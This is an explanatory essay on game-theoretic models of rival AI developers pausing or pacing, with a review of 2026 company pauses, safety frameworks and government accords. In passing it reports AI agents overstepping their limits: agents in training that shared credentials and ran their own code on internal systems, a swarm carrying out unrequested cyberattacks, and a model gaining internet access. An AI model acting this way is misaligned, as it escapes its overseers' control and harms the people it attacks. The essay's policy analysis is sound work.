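In the investment models, the irreversible step was going ahead, but in *Racing to Ruin* it is stopping. A firm that stops developing can't resume later, so stopping doesn't keep an option open. The firms also know the hazard rate from the start and learn nothing about it by waiting. The paper therefore explains when rivals would give up a dangerous technology, but it can't measure the value of keeping human control while people learn more.

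The argument also depends on stopping being permanent. A firm that sees its rival stop knows that the rival will never overtake it. A government that keeps people in charge this year could still cede control next year, so its restraint should reassure a rival less than a permanent stop would. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, allows firms to resume after a pause and to hide their newest systems.

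### Danger from development and danger from use

In the model, developing the technology creates the risk, and existing systems are safe once development stops. Some AI risks do arise during development. Clark describes how AI agents that OpenAI was training used one of the company's internal software stores as a message board. They shared login details and techniques there, and eventually managed to run their own code on the system. The agents could cause harm without any customer using them.

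But people cede control mostly through how they use AI, so two governments could stop building better systems and still hand over more decisions to the ones they have. Each handover might also add its own danger, rather than the most advanced system setting the risk for everyone. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard rate rise with the number of firms still developing. The ceiling then depends on how dangerous a single remaining firm would be, so it comes no earlier if two firms together are more dangerous than one. If two firms doubled the hazard rate in the second row of the earlier market-share table, the race could still last 3.5 years, but the chance of disaster by then would rise from 78% to 95%.

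Another extension matters more for human control. Suppose the danger stays at its highest level after everyone has stopped, because the systems are still there. The stopping condition becomes

$$\left.\frac{\partial \ln \pi(x, y)}{\partial x}\right|_{x=y=t} \le \frac{\lambda'(t)}{r+\lambda(t)}$$

where $\lambda'(t)$ is how fast the hazard rate is rising. A firm can no longer remove the danger by stopping, only keep it from getting worse. If the hazard rate is constant, as in the examples with delayed news, stopping achieves nothing and no firm ever stops. In the market-share example with a 73% share for the leader, the right-hand side never exceeds 0.4, while the left-hand side is 0.8, so the ceiling disappears.

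An organisation is in a similar position if it stops delegating new decisions to AI systems but leaves them in charge of the decisions they already make. To remove the remaining danger, it would have to take those decisions back, which it may be unable to do once it has ceded control.

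## Can rivals slow down together when a pause can be undone?

A pause that a firm can undo reassures a rival less than the permanent stop in *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh. But a rival that has paused can also restart if the other firm speeds up. In theory, this lets two rivals hold back together if racing is dangerous enough and each quickly sees what the other is doing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same two economists, works out the conditions under which rivals can slow down together. It models *pacing*, which is advancing AI capabilities no faster than the means of keeping them safe. Several heads of AI companies publicly supported pacing in September 2026.

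### Racing ahead of safety

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. Disaster is impossible while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard rate that stays the same or rises as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

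Systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, but only until safety catches up. In the last extension of *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the danger stayed at its highest level after everyone had stopped.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate $\beta$. If both firms pace along the threshold, their profits grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ with no risk. If both race, profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$ until disaster strikes. With an interest rate $r$, and for two firms that start level at the threshold, the values per unit of current profit are

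$$V_{\text{pace}} = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{race}} = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ is the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard rate that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard.

### Three regimes

Firms that pace together give up profit growth of $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. They prefer this to racing together when the effective hazard is at least that large. A leader that slows down while its rival races gives up more, $(1-g)\alpha$, because the rival's continued progress reduces the leader's profit. The leader prefers to slow down alone only when the effective hazard exceeds this larger amount.

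In the paper's main example, $\alpha$ is 2, $\beta$ is 1, the interest rate is 3 and $g$ is 0.5. These values give cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The example's effective hazard is 0.9, and the table also includes a lower and a higher hazard for comparison.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | A leader paces and its rival never catches up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not |
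| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Both are equilibria |
| 1.5 | 0.286 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in every situation is not |

These figures only illustrate the logic. At an interest rate of 10% a year, one unit of time would last 30 years, and a firm's own progress would raise its profit by about 7% a year, which is far too slow for AI.

The middle row is a coordination game. Suppose one firm is at the safety threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. During that time the leader's profit stays flat, since its own progress only makes up for its rival's. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and its payoff is

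$$\frac{1-e^{-0.6}}{3} + e^{-0.6} \times 0.3448 = 0.3396$$

A leader that races from the start gets 0.3448. If it slows down first and the rival doesn't respond, it gets 0.005 less, because the safe interval is worth less than the lost lead. If the rival slows down once it has caught up, the leader gets 0.3699, a gain of 0.025. With these figures, a leader should slow down if it sees more than about a 17% chance that its rival will respond.

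Only the leader can make this offer, because the danger depends only on the more advanced firm. If the trailing firm slowed down, it wouldn't reduce the danger and would make the leader wait longer for a joint slowdown. In the pacing equilibrium, the trailing firm therefore races until it catches up.

The other two rows need some qualification. When the hazard is low, racing is certain to be the only outcome if the firms also discount the future heavily enough. In the first row, that would take an interest rate above 4.7 if the hazard is constant. When the hazard is high, a plan to race in every situation is not an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead would depart from it, but other equilibria may still be unsafe.

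### A pause can come too late

Firms that have already raced far ahead of safety may no longer want to pause. In the main example, the hazard rate rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance above the threshold. For two firms that are level with each other, the table compares racing forever with pausing until safety catches up and then pacing.

| Distance above safety | Chance of disaster during the pause | Pausing, then pacing | Racing forever |
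|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 0.247 | 0.220 |
| 0.7 | 96% | 0.143 | 0.144 |

The firms stop preferring a pause at a distance of about 0.65, which they would reach after racing for 1.3 units of time. Beyond that point, a disaster will probably happen before safety catches up, so they would rather earn what they can in the meantime. This assumes that they count only their own lost profits. Anyone who cared about the wider harm would still want them to pause.

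A leader already above the threshold may also race a little further before it pauses, because it keeps its full lead until it slows down. The pacing equilibrium can therefore involve some danger, even when it ends with both firms moving safely along the threshold.

### Faster safety progress and patience

Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster progress on safety does not encourage racing overall. It makes racing less dangerous, but it also reduces what firms give up by pacing, and the second effect is at least as strong as the first. If safety advances at 0.8 instead of 0.5 in the main example, the effective hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.45, while the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Racing in every situation is then no longer an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the hazard does not rise more steeply as the distance grows.

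Safety research can have the opposite effect when players respond with a more powerful technology, as states sometimes did in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Firms in the pacing model can also develop more capable systems when safety improves, but a firm on the threshold still faces no danger.

Even very fast safety progress would not always prevent a race. If safety could move at almost the top speed and the other figures stayed the same, permanent pacing would still be impossible if the hazard rose by less than 2 per unit of distance, and universal racing would remain an equilibrium if it rose by up to 4.

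Patient firms are more willing to slow down because the worst danger comes late in a race. With an interest rate of 2 instead of 3, firms give more weight to that later danger. The effective hazard in the main example then rises from 0.9 to about 1.12, which is above the second cutoff, so a leader would slow down even if its rival did not. If the hazard were the same at every distance above safety, patience would make no difference.

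### The threat of a renewed race

In the equilibria so far, firms respond only to their current positions. They could also threaten to race forever if either ever stops pacing, much like the countries in the RAND model. Game theorists call this threat a *grim trigger*.

Suppose the hazard is 0.9 at every distance above safety. A firm that breaks away gets no lasting lead, because its rival sees this at once and starts racing too. The firm gets 0.345, instead of the 0.400 it would get from pacing. The rival's threat to race is credible because, at this hazard, racing is the best response to a firm that will race whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this threat sustains pacing exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together at every point, provided the hazard never exceeds the second cutoff. Their result holds for a much wider range of profit functions than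 this example uses.

A permanent race is a harsh response to what might be a mistake. The model has no false alarms, but real monitoring would, and a single false alarm could end the arrangement. The pacing equilibrium described earlier is more forgiving because a firm that has run slightly ahead can wait for its rival and then resume pacing with it.

Firms that cooperate won't necessarily choose the safest way to do so, because threats can also support cooperation that is less safe than pacing. If the interest rate plus the hazard is less than $\alpha$, both firms can earn more by taking turns, with one racing above the safety threshold while the other waits. Each accepts the other's turn because it expects to profit from its own. The main example does not meet this condition.

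### When the best models are hidden

An AI company usually has a system working internally before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, $L$, between developing a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only when it is deployed, which is also when the model starts to earn profits and cause danger.

A firm can now race in secret for $L$ units of time while its rival paces. By the time the rival notices, the firm has built a lead of $(1-g)L$, which it keeps even if the rival races from then on. With a constant hazard $\lambda$ above safety, breaking away is worth

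$$B(L) = \frac{1-e^{-bL}}{b} + \frac{e^{-bL}}{b+\beta(1-g)} \qquad \text{where } b = r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda$$

The first term covers the period before the rival responds, and the second covers the race that follows. Pacing remains an equilibrium only while $B(L)$ is no greater than the value of pacing. With the figures from the main example, the longest lag that allows it is:

| Hazard above safety | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
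|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None: they would not pace even without a lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, the secret lead makes the firm's profit during the race about 36% higher than if its rival had responded at once. A longer lag would make cheating worthwhile. Above a hazard of 1, cheating isn't worthwhile even if the rival never notices, because the danger outweighs everything the firm could gain.

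When there is a lag, both firms racing forever is also an equilibrium at every level of danger, so prompt information makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

AI companies can have more capable models internally than the ones they release. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* cites Claude Mythos Preview, which was Anthropic's most capable model when the company published a 244-page report on it in April 2026. Anthropic had no plans to release the model to the public, but in that case competitors at least learned that it existed. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company whose AI greatly speeds up its own research has a strong incentive to guard that advantage, so the gap between internal and public models could widen as AI improves.

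Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting evaluators from METR, which tests AI models, work inside the company. This would shorten the lag in their model, provided rivals learned the results.

The assumption that hidden models are harmless until deployment is doubtful, because OpenAI agents broke into company systems during training. If internal models were dangerous too, a cheating firm would face the risk before it earned any profit. That would make cheating less attractive, but it would also expose outsiders to a danger they could not see.

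### Why danger restrains rivals here but not in Tan's model

In Tan's model, the size of a shared disaster doesn't affect a country's choice between deploying first and being beaten to it, because somebody deploys either way and both countries bear the same risk. In the pacing model, however, one firm can slow down, and the other can see this and slow down too. If both do, the risk disappears, so the more dangerous the race is, the more attractive slowing down together becomes.

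The two papers also differ in that Tan varies how bad a disaster would be, while Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely it is. But severity matters in the pacing model too. At a constant hazard of 0.3, both firms would rather race. If a disaster cost each firm an additional sum proportional to its profit at the time, they would rather pace together once that sum reached about two-thirds of what a pacing firm is worth.

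The cancellation effect does reappear when a rival won't respond. If a firm is level with or behind a rival that will race whatever happens, slowing down doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival's progress keeps it just as high. The firm therefore does best by racing, however large the danger is. Tan's countries face this choice, since Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given.

If the rival instead holds back and would never notice cheating, danger can deter a firm or country from moving first in either model. A firm in the pacing model won't break away when the hazard is above the second cutoff, just as a country in Tan's model won't deploy alone when the prize is below the survival trigger. Between the two cutoffs, a firm would gain from breaking away if its rival didn't respond, but the rival's ability to speed up deters it. This kind of deterrence is impossible in Tan's model because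 the first deployment ends the game, so nobody can respond.

Which model fits AI better depends on the decision. Companies develop capabilities over years and release many AI systems along the way, so they can repeatedly observe and respond to each other. Ceding control could be a single step that rivals can't respond to in time, and Tan's model fits that decision better. Rivals might therefore slow down together for years and still face a race at the end. If they expect that race, they have a reason to prepare for it secretly during the slowdown.

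### More rivals, newcomers and the cost of safety

A pausing firm keeps the option to resume, but the model does not measure what that option is worth when people are still learning about the danger. As in *Racing to Ruin*, the firms know the danger from the start, so they gain from waiting only because the systems become safer.

The model also has only two firms. If each additional rival reduced a firm's profit as much as the first, racing together would be less profitable with more firms, so firms would prefer joint pacing at lower levels of danger. But the level of danger at which a leader would slow down alone would stay the same. The range of danger levels in which firms have to rely on each other to slow down would therefore widen.

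Other models differ on the effect of adding competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are few of them. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though they expect to lose by achieving it. Polborn (2025), a coauthor of that paper, found in a different model that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that further ones make each other less reckless. Even in that model, whether a given level of activity is an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player, which is not encouraging for a pact with many members.

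New entrants are a related problem. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the most capable open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. If the leading companies paused, open-weight developers who continued at their current pace would catch up in about four months. In the pacing equilibrium this is harmless, because a firm that catches up then slows down too. But a newcomer that expected to gain more by going ahead, or did not believe in the danger, would overtake the others and bring the risk back.

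Finally, safety in the model advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, and costs them nothing. In reality, firms pay for much of the safety research themselves, and money they spend on speed is not available for safety. If racing firms cut their safety budgets, the threshold would advance more slowly, and pacing would require them to give up more growth. Each firm would also be tempted to leave safety research to the other, since a higher threshold protects both.

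*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* lets firms choose how much to spend on safety. If one firm in the model can credibly commit to more safety and slower development, its competitors slow down too (Harris School of Public Policy, University of Chicago, 2026). Giving each firm more resources can also reduce existential risk when there are few firms, because they spend part of the extra money on safety, but it raises the risk when there are many.

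## What have AI developers and governments done so far?

By early December 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies had publicly agreed that development should slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefly held back some of their work. But the companies had not agreed on a common limit, and no American law required them to wait. The models of pacing predict roughly this outcome when rivals would all prefer a joint slowdown but cannot yet check on each other.

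### Safety commitments with a clause about rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that describes the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the protections it will put in place before going further. All three have made some of those protections depend on what competitors do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended its protections to the whole industry, and said that the company's own use of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

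Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a narrower commitment to delay development if the risks were serious and it had a significant lead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

These clauses follow the logic of a common option, in which a company that holds back protects the public much less once a rival has released a dangerous system. A clause like OpenAI's could also deter a rival, as the threat to accelerate does in the RAND model, because the rival knows that others may copy its lower standards. But if the deterrent fails, two companies have weak safeguards instead of one.

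Anthropic's version puts the burden on the leader, which makes sense in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down. But a close race may have no clear leader. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models the same score, 174, in late November. Under the February test, neither company would have had to wait. The commitment therefore does not apply in an even race, when each company has most reason to fear that the other will get ahead.

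In *Our principles*, OpenAI also predicts periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

### A company refuses, and another takes its place

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but did not allow the military to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February.

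Amodei argued for delaying autonomous weapons. He accepted that they might one day be vital to national defence, but wrote that current AI systems were not reliable enough and offered to help the Pentagon improve them. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic later sued. Within hours of the order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

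OpenAI appeared to replace a firm that had refused, but it said that it had kept similar limits. Its agreement permitted all lawful uses, and barred the models from directing autonomous weapons on their own wherever law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI also argued that its models could not steer weapons in the field because they would run only in the cloud. Sam Altman, its chief executive, soon admitted that the company had rushed, and it added stronger wording on surveillance.

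The Pentagon can weaken OpenAI's limit by rewriting its own policy. Anthropic had tried to keep control of the decision about autonomous weapons until the technology was more reliable, whereas OpenAI left most of that decision to the customer. Anthropic could keep its own models out of such weapons by refusing, but it could not make the military wait while another supplier was willing to sell. Anthropic lost a good deal by refusing, and a rival replaced it almost immediately. The refusal may still have had some effect, since OpenAI had to defend its terms in public, but nobody can tell what OpenAI would have signed otherwise.

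### Asking for an option to buy time

At Davos in January, Amodei and Hassabis offered to support a pause if every competitor paused too. Neither could bring that about, so they gave up nothing by offering. In July, employees of the leading companies asked governments to help make that condition achievable.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,171 signatures, warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that society "may need the option to buy time". Each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a pause. In real-options terms, they wanted to create an option to wait and leave the decision to use it until later.

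The signatories included senior leaders such as Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control* reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also called publicly for common safety standards and closer cooperation between governments and AI companies.

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed going further, for two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Second, a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

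His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did. The other two depend on other companies and governments.

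Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models then could not act as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later models. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, which would meet Fisher's condition that the decision-maker must learn something by waiting. He believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

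Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman added that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Forgoing the sale could have been a real sacrifice, but by the end of the month the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

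The leaders had not agreed on what slowing down would mean in practice or on whether they needed permission. Amodei thought some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, but Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

### Washington, Beijing and the size of the lead

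Amodei wrote that if democratic countries slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. If the leading Chinese developers are about four months behind, as Epoch AI estimates for the best open-weight models, democracies could slow down by only a few months, far less than the year or two that Amodei wants. A longer delay would require an agreement with China or a bigger lead, which is one reason he also supports restrictions on chip exports.

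The Trump administration opposed any slowdown, and ABC News listed the president's opposition among the main obstacles to one, along with competition at home and abroad. On 29 September, Trump brought the industry's leaders to the White House to sign a safety agreement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

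OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The accord may help companies learn what their rivals are doing, if the evaluators can report it, but it does not limit how fast companies can develop AI.

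Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, writes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI development are growing. Senator Bernie Sanders has already proposed forcing a pause.

Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart, but Chinese institutions have since sounded more worried. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. China's economic planning agency also promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of a system. Both statements show concern about safety, but neither is an offer to slow AI development.

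The White House has taken one practical step with China by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The hotline does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, but it could make a small disaster more useful as a warning, because the two countries cannot draw the same lesson from an accident that one of them keeps secret.

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still, but only the speed limit would directly give people more time to learn before a more capable system arrives.

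### Four short slowdowns

OpenAI and Anthropic took action as well as making statements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's September pause, and Axios reported the August pause. Lotz describes the two steps Anthropic announced on 30 November.

| What the company held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, from August | Two weeks | Other training |
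| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September | 11 days | Product launches |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model, from November | At least six weeks | Use of the models it already had |
| Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | The same research with older models |

Neither company made these steps conditional on a rival doing the same, so both went further than the conditional clauses in their safety frameworks would suggest. But a rival can gain little from a short delay.

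In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This is close to the textbook case for waiting, because the company had learned something and changed how it worked by the time it resumed. The pause did not slow the spread of AI, though. On 29 September, while it was still in force, OpenAI presented a set of products designed to make AI more independent in everyday life, which encouraged customers to delegate more to the models it was already selling.

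Anthropic carried on while OpenAI paused. It later published charts that included data on three models it had never released, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public one, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These dates do not show that Anthropic sped up to exploit OpenAI's pause, but there is no sign in them that it slowed down in response either. OpenAI did not visibly fall behind, since the two companies' public models had level scores by late November. The pauses therefore seem to have set OpenAI back little, though nobody knows how far it would have got without them.

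Anthropic's six-week delay is the longest of the four. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment work, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It is too early to know whether rivals will take advantage of the delay, because it runs into January.

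The 14-day wait is much weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 12 weeks, and the delay could be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

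Amodei proposes that a future law require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Over six generations, that would add up to at most 12 to 18 months, about the extra time he asked for in September. The difference between 14 days and 60 or 90 roughly shows how much less Anthropic is willing to do alone than under a law that bound everyone.

Amodei now says that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. In January he favoured a pause if everyone joined. The two positions are compatible if he has concluded that not everyone will. He also says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

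Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts its own interests, and that by racing to build superintelligence it leads others to race too. The theory supports his last point, since a company that gets ahead and keeps going shortens the time its rivals think they have.

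### Sharing information

The companies have matched each other most readily in sharing information. After Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 22 November, Pachocki published figures on how well each of OpenAI's models, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model from that month, predicts text after its initial training. Researchers call this measure *pretraining loss*, or perplexity when they express it another way. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki suggested using it to set limits that every developer would observe.

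*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned Pachocki's idea into a formal proposal. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a series of limits that developers could pass only after putting safeguards in place. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading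 laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

Anthropic responded within days. On 4 December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures "in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using this one as a limit. In particular, it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code.

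OpenAI and Anthropic made their disclosures twelve days apart. This is an example of one rival taking a step to its own disadvantage and the other following, and it reveals a little more about both companies' hidden models. The companies shared information about how fast they were moving, but neither agreed to slow down.

METR had unusually broad access to study how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is understandable, but outside evaluation reassures rivals only if they learn enough to believe the result, and the most convincing evidence may also be what would help them catch up.

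### Cheap talk or common knowledge?

Critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an interest in slowing the others down. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that protect established companies.

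The stock market's reaction gives this reading some support. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day Amodei announced the delay and set out his proposals for a law. Investors may have thought that a six-week delay would cost little or that regulation would suit Anthropic, or they may have been reacting to something else. However, Amodei wants individual states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have obeyed the regulations. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. Still, large firms can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than small ones.

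There is also reason to doubt promises of restraint without questioning anyone's motives. In the more dangerous of the two RAND examples, a country that accelerates gets a payoff of 50 if its rival is careful and 30 if its rival accelerates too. A country that plans to accelerate therefore wants its rival to be careful, which gives it a reason to promise restraint itself. A country that intends to keep its promise would say the same thing, so the promise alone does not help the rival tell which kind of country it faces.

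Talk can still be useful if both sides would prefer to hold back together. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate. *Common knowledge* means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Before the summer, the head of a laboratory who privately wanted to slow down could still assume that competitors did not. After 12 September, that assumption was much harder to defend, a change that can matter in a coordination game.

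The public statements established only that the companies' leaders say they want a joint slowdown. Each company can still wonder whether the others would keep to one under pressure from investors or governments, or whether they are hiding a stronger model. The best evidence on those questions comes from steps that require some sacrifice, such as publishing pretraining loss figures or delaying a model for six weeks. The exchange of loss figures suggests that the companies will match each other's steps when the sacrifice is modest and the steps are easy to see. None of them has yet faced the harder test of pausing for months while a rival catches up.

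## What would restore the value of waiting?

Rivals would again have a reason to wait if they gained less by going first, if they lost more when their own deployment failed, or if each could see what the other was doing in time to respond. The threat of sabotage, or a treaty that stops any country from deciding alone, would be a stronger remedy because it would keep a rival from deploying at all.

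In the two-government example, a government gains only 1 by moving if its rival waits, but 30 if its rival moves too. A weak remedy can therefore remove the temptation to move first, but removing the fear of being left behind takes a much stronger one.

### Sharing the prize

Suppose the government that moves first must give the other a share, $s$, of the benefit if the system proves trustworthy. That benefit has an expected value of 60, so moving alone is now worth $28 - 60s$. If the share is above 1/60, or about 1.7%, this is less than the 27 that each government expects if both wait, so a government that trusts its rival to wait does better by waiting too.

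A government that expects its rival to move gets $60s - 32$ by waiting and −2 by moving. Waiting catches up only when the share reaches one half. For shares between 1/60 and one half, the best choice depends on trust. A government should wait if it thinks the chance that its rival will wait is above

$$\frac{30 - 60s}{29}$$

| Share passed on | Moving alone | Waiting while the rival moves | Trust needed to wait |
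|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | −32 | No amount is enough |
| 1/60 | 27 | −31 | 100% |
| 10% | 22 | −26 | 83% |
| 30% | 10 | −14 | 41% |
| 50% | −2 | −2 | None |

With a 30% share, two governments could both wait even if each thought the other was only 50% likely to wait. But the share has to grow as the system looks safer. If the system is 80% likely to be trustworthy instead of 60%, the leader has to give up at least 35% for waiting to be the best response even to a rival who waits.

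Tan derives the share that would stop countries from deploying too early in the model of a shared catastrophe. As before, $I$ is the leader's investment, $\pi$ the probability that the system is safe, $D$ the loss that each country suffers if it is not, and $S$ the follower's share. The preemption trigger, the value of the prize at which a country would rather lead than follow, has to rise to the social trigger, at which the two countries together break even:

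$$\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi} = \frac{I + 2(1-\pi)D}{\pi} \quad\Rightarrow\quad S^* = \frac{(1-\pi)D}{I + 2(1-\pi)D}$$

With an investment of 10, a safety probability of 80% and a loss of 100, this gives $20/50$, or 0.4. The preemption trigger rises from 12.5 to 62.5. The prize at which a country would gain by deploying alone also rises to 62.5, because the leader keeps less of it. At that prize, leading and following are each worth zero, so if the prize is smaller, no country gains by deploying, whatever it expects its rival to do.

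The critical share depends little on the size of the disaster. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the share would rise only from 40% to 49%. So governments that disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be could still agree on a share of nearly half.

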